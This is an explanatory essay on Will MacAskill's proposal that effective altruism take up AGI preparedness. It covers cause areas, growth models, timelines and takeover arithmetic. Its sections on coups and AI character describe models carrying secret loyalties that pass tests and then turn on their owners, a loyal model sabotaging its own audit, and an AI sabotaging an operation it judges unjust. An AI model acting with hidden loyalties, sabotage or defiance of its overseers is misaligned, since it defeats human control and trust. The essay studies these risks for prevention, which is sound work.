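# Will MacAskill's proposal to refocus effective altruism on the transition to AGI

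## What is MacAskill asking effective altruists to do?

Effective altruism (EA) is about using evidence and reason to do the most good with a given amount of time and money. *Find the best ways to help others*, the movement's introductory web page, calls it "both an ongoing research project and a global movement". Its members donate, choose careers, and argue at length over which problems to prioritize. They call a broad problem of this kind, such as global health or factory farming, a cause area.

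The philosopher William MacAskill helped to start effective altruism. He met Toby Ord, another philosopher, in early 2009. In *Will MacAskill*, a profile on the movement's website, MacAskill recalls that the two launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, at the end of that year. He later cofounded 80,000 Hours (2011), which advises people on careers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (2012), which runs conferences and an online forum and supports local groups. He left a post at Oxford in 2024 and now works on what he calls AGI preparedness at Forethought, a research organisation he also cofounded.

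Effective altruism at first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) recounts this history from the critics' side. By 2025 MacAskill counted five main areas of work, the classic causes: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety (work meant mainly to stop AI systems from acting against human intentions), biorisk (mainly the danger of catastrophic pandemics) and "meta" work on the movement itself.

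### A movement losing its recruits

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors and was later convicted of fraud by a jury. *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, a question on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, starts from the common view that EA lost funding and reputation, though the questioner attributed much of the trouble in Sydney to students no longer attending in person. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*, engagement with the Centre's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

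Over the same years AI safety stopped being a branch of EA and became a field with its own institutions. The change was clearest on campuses, where AI safety student groups went from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years. *AI safety university organizing* notes that many of them spun out of EA groups. In *AI safety field building vs EA CB* ("CB" is community building), a former organiser of Stanford's EA group argued that people who could do well at building either the EA community or the AI safety field would generally do more good by building AI safety. In July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that the funder Open Philanthropy was handing its support for AI safety student organisers to Kairos, a small organisation that trains people for the field.

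Some of this was deliberate. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on growing the longtermist side of EA, wrote the memo *EA and Longtermism* in July 2022 and published it the following June. (Longtermism is the view that people should do much more than they now do to protect future generations.) Zabel (2023) advised EAs whose priority was existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent ruin, to talk more about the danger and less about EA or longtermism when recruiting. People who think a recklessly developed technology might soon kill their families don't need a theory of altruism to want to stop it, and Zabel suspected the theory was putting good people off.

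Zabel advised a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years, while keeping the EA route into the work strong. Zabel also warned that EAs might one day conclude that the wellbeing of digital minds, which are now on MacAskill's list, mattered more than misaligned AI, and that recruits who cared only about existential risk would then be less help.

In 2023 Ben West, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sketched several "third waves" that might follow once AI safety went mainstream. EA could drift back to its causes outside AI, or it could stay at the "forefront of weirdness". In the second case, AI safety would separate from EA, and the people who used to work on it would turn to digital sentience and other subjects not yet discussed in respectable circles.

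The Centre's own answer was to commit to no cause in particular. Zach Robinson, its chief executive, set out in August 2024 what he called a principles-first approach, which defines EA by its way of choosing priorities and not by a fixed list of causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism would promote four principles:

- scope sensitivity: saving a thousand lives matters a lot more than saving ten
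- a scout mindset: trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's own ideas
- impartiality: helping those who need it most, however distant or unlike oneself
- recognition of tradeoffs: time and money are limited, so people have to prioritise

Robinson argued, among other things, that such a community can adapt, whereas one devoted purely to making AI safe would be much less able to take on later problems such as "post-AGI governance or digital sentience". MacAskill said something close to this fourteen months later, so his disagreement with the principles-first camp is narrower than it first appears. He agrees with the framing but suspects that people use it as an excuse to keep the old causes.

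### The third way

*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) began as a memo for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who run and fund the movement's institutions, and appeared on the EA Forum on 10 October 2025. MacAskill starts from two attitudes he kept meeting. The first, which he heard mostly from people deep in AI safety and governance, is that EA is a legacy movement. On this view, EA spotted the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else, and now that it has found the key problem of the age, its members can work on that problem and let the movement fade. The second attitude, which he met more diffusely, is that EA should go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

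He rejects both and proposes what he calls a third way. He wants EA to take on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, build it into the movement's identity, and treat it as "a major focus (but far from the only focus)". He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence), in its full sense, to mean an AI that matches human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, costs less than they do, and needs no more examples than they do to learn something new. Enlightenment thinkers helped build the social, cultural and institutional framework of the modern era, and he suggests that EA could contribute to a second Enlightenment that works out a framework for the age of AGI.

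He puts rough numbers on the proposal, each with a "maybe" or an "or more" attached:

- Of the content in EA curricula, 30% or more would deal with causes other than AI safety, biorisk, animal welfare and global health.
- Of public EA debate online, perhaps 50% would be about making the transition to a post-AGI society go well.
- Of the people in EA, perhaps 15% would work primarily on causes outside the classic ones for now, rising to 30% or more over time. A larger share, 50% or more, would have such work in mind as something they might move into within a few years.

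He doesn't explain how he arrived at any of these figures, and they measure different things. The curriculum and career figures count only work beyond the classic causes. The figure for online debate covers the whole transition, which on a natural reading includes AI safety, so a forum full of AI safety posts could get near 50% without discussing any new causes. He sets the debate figure higher because he thinks AGI preparedness is fresher material and because writing about AI already draws more readers.

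AI already had a large place in EA before MacAskill wrote. At the Centre's EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of main-stage content covered questions that cut across causes. Of the rest, Robinson reported, 64% was on reducing existential risk, 21% on global health and development and 15% on animal welfare. So MacAskill's request is largely about which AI problems get attention. His new menu keeps all five classic entries and adds eleven, in no order of priority. He offers it as an illustration and does not expect the entries to get equal weight. They fall into four rough groups.

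| Group | Cause | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems themselves | AI character | The dispositions and values an AI should have, including whether it should mostly follow instructions or have virtues of its own |
| | AI welfare | The interests of AI systems, if they can be harmed or benefited |
| | Economic and political rights of AIs | Whether AIs should, for example, own property or have a political voice |
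| Who holds power | AI-enabled coups | A person or small group seizing power with AI in place of human supporters |
| | Democracy preservation | Keeping democratic institutions working through the transition |
| | Gradual disempowerment | Humans losing influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, with no sudden takeover |
| How people think and decide | AI-driven persuasion and epistemic disruption | AI that manipulates people or makes the truth harder to find |
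| | AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination | Tools that help people think, choose and cooperate |
| The long run | Space governance | Rules for claiming and using resources beyond Earth |
| | S-risks | Futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale |
| | Macrostrategy | Research on the big picture, from which priorities among all the others follow |

MacAskill's first main reason for the change is that he thinks the AGI-related causes other than technical alignment and biorisk together matter at least as much as those two, and some of them have almost nobody working on them. His second is that EA feels "intellectually adrift" to him, and such a rich set of open questions could revive it. A supporting reason, which others pressed on him, is that even within AI safety and biorisk, people with an EA cast of mind do far more valuable work than their colleagues.

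MacAskill says the new causes are big and nearly empty, but his career figure is only 15% because he thinks they cannot yet absorb many people. They lack the organisations and fellowships that make AI safety easy to enter, and he compares their state to that of AI takeover risk or biorisk around 2014. For a while, he expects a lot of discussion, a few people doing the groundwork, and most people pursuing other careers with the intention of switching later. Money may be less scarce than applicants. In the comments under *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a member of an Open Philanthropy grantmaking team invited funding applications for building up the fields he lists, and said the team was open to funding more of this work than it received proposals for.

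MacAskill says in a footnote that his third way resembles West's "forefront of weirdness", and he points readers to a recent post by Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, as making many of the same points. Koehler argues that because nobody yet has a settled plan for making AGI go well, the effort needs people who can keep changing course and who reason in openly moral terms, and that EA trains such people better than the available alternatives. A reader could accept this argument and still care only about AI safety, so MacAskill also needs the claim that the eleven additions are worth the effort.

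MacAskill says that Zabel's advice may have been right when Zabel gave it, but that people have since gone too far in that direction, partly because of FTX and the explosion of interest in AI. Zabel agreed in the comments and welcomed the pushback, but disputed the impression that people had abandoned EA. According to Zabel, most of EA's intellectual core still hold EA values and work on AI risk for EA reasons, but no longer think that acting on those values requires much attention to EA itself. MacAskill strongly agreed. If Zabel is right, MacAskill is asking these people to speak up about a commitment they already have, which is much easier than persuading them to return to one they had given up.

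### What he is not claiming

MacAskill added a list of disclaimers because readers of early drafts thought his views were more extreme than they are. He does not want EA to go "all in" on AGI preparedness. He thinks people should work out for themselves where they can do the most good, and he expects many to disagree with him. He sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years, and he wants a movement that could cope with that. He treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years. He also does not want EA to stop growing or become a discussion club, though he thinks its culture now needs more attention than its size.

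He also argues that the case doesn't require longtermism, because the transition will be so fast and so large that a common-sense concern for future generations is enough. Anyone who still disagrees, he says, can work on something else within EA. His claim about longtermism is plausible for coups or mass persuasion, which would hurt people alive today, but less plausible for space governance, where most of the stakes lie far in the future.

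MacAskill compares effective altruism to Y Combinator, the start-up investor. Y Combinator will back a company in any sector, but he estimates that about 90% of its recent companies work on AI, because that is where the expected revenue is. The only primary source he could find gave "over 50%" for one batch in 2024. A principles-first movement could likewise put most of its effort into one area without abandoning its principles, though he thinks it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to do so.

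### Forums, conferences and campuses

MacAskill admits he has thought harder about the direction EA should take than about how to get there, and calls his practical suggestions "pretty warm takes". Several of them concern people he calls old hands, who are well into their careers and have gone quiet about EA. He wants others to "harangue" them into talking about EA ideas on podcasts, posting on the EA Forum and being open about their affiliation with EA. He thinks even two podcasts or posts a year from such a person are much better than none. He planned to do about one podcast a month himself.

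MacAskill wants the Forum to become the obvious place to discuss AGI preparedness, perhaps with a set of classic posts at the top of the site. He thinks the people who maintain the core EA curricula should add more on preparing for a post-AGI world. 80,000 Hours could also publish more on careers in the neglected areas, though he thinks it has already moved a long way in that direction. He wants more experienced people to attend conferences, and suggests separate events that feel less like a job fair and more like a place to learn. Some of these would be devoted to the new causes and held near where the experienced people work.

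MacAskill expects his most controversial suggestion to be that the shift on campuses from EA groups to AI safety groups is probably a mistake, at least in its extent. He concedes that he does not know the details of local groups. He reasons that if the typical member is 20 and needs three years before contributing anything meaningful to AI safety, a student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at best. That is late if AGI comes soon, which is when extra safety researchers are needed most. Work on the newer causes keeps more of its value if AGI comes later, and some of it would still be useful after it is settled whether alignment succeeds. He adds that university is a time when people have room for big, strange ideas.

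The best counterargument MacAskill has heard is that AI safety is growing fast, and a campus with only an EA group misses out on that growth. He finds this argument strong, so he proposes a compromise in which AI safety groups cover more of the new topics and campuses have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events on AGI preparedness. He praises BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, for adding AI-enabled coups to a reading list, but thinks it could go much further.

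The half of the compromise that keeps EA groups going may have a problem, judging by one commenter's experience at university. The commenter found the AI safety group far more exciting than the EA group, because it attracted people who wanted to act on ideas, while the EA group attracted people who wanted to talk about them. The commenter thought AGI preparedness could revive EA groups, but worried that such speculative subjects might encourage members to keep talking.

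Campuses have since moved further in the direction MacAskill regretted. Kairos announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million, and its Pathfinder programme for student organisers had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog (2026) began a drive to start groups at dozens of top universities that could sustain one but had none, in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*. With that much money and staff behind AI safety groups, the more likely way for students to hear about coups or AI rights is for those groups to add these topics to their syllabuses.

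## What important work does MacAskill think AI safety leaves out?

MacAskill had made the case for many of his additions seven months before the EA Forum post, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, also at Forethought. They think advanced AI will bring many problems in quick succession besides alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and that some of these will need to be solved before AI can solve them. They were arguing against a view they found common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. On that view, everything depends on alignment, because humans will lose control for good if it fails and the aligned AI can sort out the rest if it succeeds.

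### A century of progress in ten years

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To estimate how fast AI research effort is growing, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents per million. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI workers the world can run by 25 each year. That is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate.

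They think 25 is an underestimate, because developers can use the gains to make AIs smarter instead of more numerous. Since even a huge growth rate matters little while AI contributes little to research, their calculation starts at parity, the point where AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. They thought parity was fairly likely within a decade or two.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's model finds that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. The model accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for extra researchers partly duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and compare it with two scenarios for the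 ten years after parity.

| Growth over the ten years after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, electricity shortages stop training runs from growing at the moment of parity, and other progress slows by about 30%. Even so, research effort grows a thousand times more than the raised requirement. (A later passage puts the conservative total at ten billion, which contradicts the paper's table, but the argument works with the smaller number.) The aggressive scenario adds a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that produces better AI. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research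 effort at least doubles the software's performance. The paper puts the odds of that at roughly even.

The model is more sensitive to diminishing returns than to the growth rates. A 600-fold increase in effort produces a century of progress, while the conservative scenario's ten million-fold increase produces only a little over three centuries. If discoveries get harder somewhat faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, far more effort would be needed for the same progress.

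They acknowledged that some of their inputs were uncertain. They put the growth of computing power in the largest training runs at 4.5-fold a year, but a footnote gave a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022–2024. They also called their estimate of 2.5-fold growth in computing power for running AI very rough.

Research also needs laboratories and time, which AI can't multiply so easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to bring the average across fields to a century's progress even if medicine stood still, and that abundant AI labour would get far more out of each experiment. This makes the headline claim easier to believe but changes what it means, since a century of progress in mathematics and software would not by itself build a drone army. Their argument for that danger also requires an "industrial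 explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. The case for dangers that mostly need software, such as mass persuasion, is therefore stronger than the case for those that need a vast new industrial base.

### The grand challenges, and why some can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times faster. The United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Human thought doesn't speed up along with the technology, so they compare this to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

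They use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would greatly affect the value of present and future life. AI takeover is one, but they leave it mostly to other writers. Their own list includes:

- new weapons (enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar)
- power concentrated in very few hands
- regimes that make their values permanent by staffing the state with AIs whose loyalty never wavers
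- the treatment of digital minds
- claims to resources in space
- persuasion and propaganda by AI

They also count missed opportunities, such as failing to use AI to help people reason or failing to share the new wealth. They point out that many of these problems are no more about AI than the problems of the Industrial Revolution were about steam engines. A field focused on how AI systems behave would not naturally work on them.

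MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it might be sensible to leave some problems to aligned superintelligence. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster, and they expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait.

Their best counterexample is a seizure of power by humans. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country before superintelligence exists. The group would control superintelligence once it was built, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

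Some opportunities also disappear before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China could agree today that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share power with the other. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Treaties and elections also take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. People can also work now to improve the help AI will give, for example by making sure that officials are allowed to use advanced AI and that it doesn't flatter them.

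The argument from precedent is weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected a major new agreement on outer space by about 2027 and hoped that rules made then would last. But a country about to control most of the solar system's resources would have an enormous incentive to break those rules. They answer that a clear violation would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could.

### Better futures and viatopia

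These arguments show that other problems exist and that some are urgent, but not that they matter as much as survival. MacAskill took up that question in *Better Futures*, an August 2025 essay series. Forethought's *Our research* page describes the series as being about improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill argues in it that improving those futures deserves the same priority as preventing catastrophe, according to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*.

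The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future would be on average if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of survival is 80% and that a surviving world would on average achieve a quarter of the best possible value. The expected value is then 20% of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 25%, while doubling the quality of surviving worlds would raise it to 40%. Someone who expects nearly every surviving world to be close to the best possible would find that removing threats to survival adds more. The calculation also doesn't account for which number is easier to change.

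MacAskill expects surviving worlds to fall short partly because he thinks any single person or group in charge would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection (80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, 2026). He adds that the people who win total power tend to be much worse than average, and names Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples.

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state of society that is on track to reach a near-best future without having settled what that future is. He compares it to the US Constitutional Convention, which set a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. He says philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian because nobody yet knows what an ideal society would be, and that "protopianism", which means fixing one obvious problem at a time, could miss a threat to humanity's existence.

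Hardly anyone opposes viatopia, a society that can steer itself somewhere good, so the idea has little content when put so generally. MacAskill makes it more specific by adding that power should be spread widely. Many people who worry about existential risk disagree, and would accept a few powerful actors, or even one, to get humanity through the dangerous period. MacAskill also thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build AGI than for the United States to build it alone, because any one democracy might turn authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. He leaves open how much power AIs and future generations should have, and when the biggest decisions should be made.

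### AI-enabled coups

Coups have always needed the cooperation of people, who can refuse orders that an army of obedient machines might follow. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) recall in *The importance of AI character* that Soviet plotters in 1991 ordered the special forces unit Alpha Group to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to such a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its AIs, so that military robots pass their security tests and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to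 gain power until a coup is possible.

MacAskill and Moorhouse listed possible projects in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (March 2026). They want an independent organisation to audit AI models for sabotage and hidden loyalties. Its researchers might test whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit meant to expose it. A colleague with a national security background could draft standards for military AI, or argue for a law requiring companies to show that their models have no hidden goals. Governments could also buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't take control of them all.

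The auditor's independence matters because a company's leader can cancel an internal audit, and the leader may be the person who planted the loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose a coalition of machine learning researchers who would refuse to work for any company or government project that crosses agreed red lines. The researchers will lose most of their leverage once AI does their jobs.

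### AI character

MacAskill and Davidson define character as the stable dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations, including those where considerations conflict. Even an AI that rigidly follows rules has a character in this sense, and that character belongs to the whole system, including the instructions and filters around the model.

In one of their scenarios, a general tells the AI managing a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. An AI that obeys the law itself, but has no rule against building AIs that break it, does what he asks, while an AI with a different character refuses and reports him. But a stronger conscience isn't always better. In another scenario, a conscientious AI sabotages a military operation it reasonably believes to be unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's purely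 obedient model.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours in February 2026, suggested that complete obedience might be safest, since an AI with no aims of its own has no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument but said he wasn't sure whether it works. He thinks an AI trained on human writing may pick up goals anyway, so developers might do better to give it harmless ones. He favours giving AIs mild, uncontroversial prosocial drives, and thinks the question of which approach is safer should be tested experimentally.

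MacAskill and Davidson take most seriously the objection that today's choices about AI character will have no lasting effect, because companies will build what customers and armies want, and determined users will jailbreak or retrain whatever they are given. They reply that only a handful of companies are likely to lead, with room to differ, and that the public hasn't yet decided what to expect of AI. They add that constitutional crises are too rare for the market to shape how an AI behaves in one.

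That last reply works for customers but less well for governments. MacAskill and Davidson expect people in power to make demands once AI could help overthrow them. They want to negotiate those demands early and settle on AI characters that a broad coalition of powerful people can accept, which they call "compromise alignment". Such a coalition would probably ban coups against its own members more readily than it would limit its own use of AI.

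The practical work is easier to picture than in most of the new causes. Forethought proposes an independent evaluator that would check whether models behave as their companies publicly say they should, in long conversations with real people or in groups of AIs. Researchers could also work out whether an AI should obey a law that nobody enforces, or help with a grab for power that is technically legal. Few people do this work now. MacAskill told Wiblin that Anthropic and OpenAI had character teams and that, when he last heard, Google DeepMind had none.

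### AI welfare

Nobody knows whether AI systems can be harmed, and commercial pressure will make it harder to find out. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that customers want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies will probably build AIs that act as if they do. Owners also benefit if their AIs deny being sentient or say they like to serve. What an AI says about its own feelings is therefore poor evidence either way.

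Human rights don't work well for beings that can copy themselves. If every running copy had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would win elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly want research into which rights, such as owning property, making contracts or suing, make sense for AIs. They also suggest that, at a minimum, a sentient AI should be able to say truthfully what it wants, refuse a task for good reasons, and express a wish to leave its situation.

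Wei Dai, commenting under *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, doubted that people can solve AI welfare in time, since it may depend on understanding consciousness. MacAskill replied that people should judge the work by how much good it can be expected to do, not by whether it will solve the problem. Minimum standards could do good without a full solution, because a government could adopt them before philosophers agree. But if the standards apply to sentient AIs, someone still has to decide which AIs those are.

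The project list has no entry devoted to AI welfare. The closest is an organisation that would make deals with AIs, mainly for safety. It would never lie to an AI, would hold money in escrow, and would pay AIs that admit to being misaligned. MacAskill has suggested offering a million dollars for proof of misalignment. An AI that valued every dollar equally and had an even chance of seizing a quadrillion-dollar world economy would want at least $500 trillion to stay loyal, so he also proposes training AIs to prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on a much larger gain. The AIs would still have to believe that the offer was real and not another test.

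### Are these fields ready for more people?

MacAskill claims that someone who enters one of the neglected areas now will generally do more good than one more person would in technical safety research. He also says these areas can't take many people yet. Both claims can be true only if the few who enter can tell useful work from harmful work.

A commenter called "cb" agreed that AI character and digital minds may matter about as much as AI safety, but pointed out that such young fields offer even less mentoring and feedback. Early workers could easily achieve nothing, or do damage by steering a field in a poor direction. The few people with the judgement for such work would also be valuable in AI safety, and cb wasn't sure it was worth diverting them. cb also suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Still, cb thought it reasonable to keep these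 areas in mind for a switch in three or four years, which is close to what MacAskill recommends for most people.

The 2026 project list partly addresses this objection by giving people definite things to build. Some of the projects would also produce feedback, since an audit either finds a planted backdoor or misses it. But most need a founder, and the list suggests founders such as former machine learning researchers, with help from experienced campaigners. A student would find little on the list to join. Money is not the main obstacle, judging by Eli Rose's invitation to apply for funding from the Open Philanthropy team mentioned earlier, although Rose added that the team doesn't necessarily fund every area.

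Jakob Lohmar, another commenter, thought MacAskill should put less emphasis on investing in the new causes and more on finding out which deserve it. MacAskill had already conceded to a different commenter that some might turn out to be "damp squibs", though he was confident that others would not. Space governance shows what Lohmar's approach might look like. In the project list, Forethought was much less confident about space than about the other ideas, because it might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion, and Forethought had three full-time scholars spending six months on the question. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about a 5% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a decisive advantage, and about an 85% chance that it gives a big but recoverable lead. Donors can use even rough estimates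 like these, and coups, character and welfare would benefit from similar attempts.

Benjamin M. objected that AI ethicists and others outside EA had already been working on some of these problems, particularly AI's effect on democracy. If so, a few of the areas are less neglected than MacAskill suggests, and some of the mentors cb found missing may exist outside EA. A newcomer interested in AI and democracy could start by asking to work with them.

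## Does the case depend on when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is?

MacAskill's proposal depends on a forecast, and people can reject it for opposite reasons. If AGI is three years away, causes that need years of groundwork seem hard to justify, and if it is a century away, most of them can wait. People who expect AI systems to seize control from humans may also think little else matters until that danger has passed.

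### Too soon, or not soon at all

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill concedes that work on the newer causes does less good if AGI arrives within about three years. He says it still does some good, and does comparatively better if AGI comes later or AI improves more gradually. He doubts that people should plan for short timelines anyway on the grounds that their efforts would count most there. A longer wait gives a movement time to grow and lets people decide with better information, while a very fast transition would be chaotic, with everyone "flying blind". He also thinks the chaos lowers the stakes of surviving a rushed transition, because he expects the future that follows to be less valuable, on average, than one that follows a slower transition.

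He turns the objection around with his example of the 20-year-old student who contributes nothing to AI safety before 2028, and who would get only a few years of useful work even on MacAskill's median forecast. He didn't think the argument was a "slam-dunk" yet but expected it to get stronger over the next couple of years. He is right about the delay, since a student who starts in December 2026 contributes from late 2029 at the earliest. But the delay is the same in every field, including the prevention of AI-enabled coups, which are MacAskill's own best example of a problem that can't wait. The argument works better for causes that people can still work on after they know whether alignment has succeeded, such as the rights of AIs.

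Yarrow Bouchard, commenting in October 2025, thought the whole discussion premature. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and was more than 95% confident in that judgement. Bouchard's AGI has to match humans in reliability, in coping with new problems, in original ideas and in how few examples it needs to learn. That is close to MacAskill's full sense of the term, so the two mostly disagree about the date. (MacAskill also calls GPT-4 "the first very weak AGI", which Bouchard thought was either untrue or meaningless.)

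Events in 2026 have overturned some of Bouchard's reasons. Bouchard wrote that language models had produced no new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, despite trillions of tokens of output. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. Bouchard also expected agents to improve little, because they have no store of training data comparable to the internet's text. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

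Bouchard's distrust of benchmarks has held up better. Bouchard argued that the real test was economically useful work, and the research group Epoch AI ran a similar test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on any task drawn from Epoch's work.

A figure under 0.1% would have been hard to defend even if every argument held. Bouchard cited a 2022 forecast in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. Bouchard also cited a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 under one description of AGI and by 2037 under another. Sjlver, a commenter, accepted that long timelines were plausible but thought, more reasonably, that the evidence left a wide range of dates open.

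Forecasts still differ a great deal, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much harder goal, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming such AI arrives this century. Both groups answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

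It isn't obvious whose forecasts to believe. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, asked EA Forum readers what they would want to know before giving away $20 million. One reader, Noah Birnbaum, wanted to know how much weight to give generalist forecasters relative to experts in the field, given some evidence that superforecasters do badly at forecasting AI.

MacAskill's plan to reassess after five years partly addresses this uncertainty. Spending on AI can't keep taking a larger share of the economy forever. If that share reaches its ceiling before better-than-human AI appears, he thinks the chance of such AI arriving in any given year will fall a lot, and timelines will probably become much longer. Five years from his essay is late 2030, two years before Bouchard's window ends. Some of MacAskill's causes would still matter if AGI were long delayed, because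 mass persuasion and tools for better reasoning are possible with capable AI short of AGI.

### Two sums about takeover

MacAskill granted that his main arguments might seem very weak to someone who thinks AI takeover very likely. Toby Ord, who launched Giving What We Can with him, replied that they might not be weak even then. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people squander most of the future's value anyway. A near-best future requires avoiding both dangers, so its chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Removing one danger raises that to 10%. Halving both dangers to 45% raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%.

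MacAskill had been imagining someone with less evenly balanced worries, who sees a 90% risk of takeover and thinks other problems that people could influence will reduce the future's expected value by half. That leaves 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% of the best possible value. Removing takeover risk would raise this to 50%, while halving both the risk and the other losses would raise it to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41%. Removing takeover risk is better in this case, but MacAskill thought halving both would probably be easier than eliminating takeover risk.

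The same multiplication fills in the steps they left out.

| Change | Ord's numbers | MacAskill's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Remove takeover risk | 10% | 50% |
| Remove the other losses | 10% | 10% |
| Halve takeover risk only | 5.5% | 27.5% |
| Halve the other losses only | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Halve both | 30.25% | 41.25% |

Ord and MacAskill both treat a future under AI takeover as worth nothing and assume that work on one danger leaves the other unchanged. The second assumption may be wrong, since work on one danger could reduce or increase the other. Successfully aligned AI might help with everything else, but a coup leader would also want perfectly obedient AI.

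The changes in the table are also far larger than any one person or donor could bring about, so a one-point change is a more useful comparison. With MacAskill's numbers, cutting takeover risk from 90% to 89% raises the total from 5% to 5.5%, while cutting the other losses from 50% to 49% raises it only to 5.1%. For someone with these beliefs, the newer causes are the better choice only if cutting those other losses by a point takes less than a fifth of the effort of cutting takeover risk by a point.

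That may well be true. Some of MacAskill's causes have almost nobody working on them, so the easiest gains may still be available. But this is a claim about how tractable the problems are, which the sums can't establish. The ratio also shifts as AI safety succeeds. Once takeover risk is down to 45%, reducing the other losses by a point is worth slightly more than reducing takeover risk by a point.

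### Would superintelligence settle the rest anyway?

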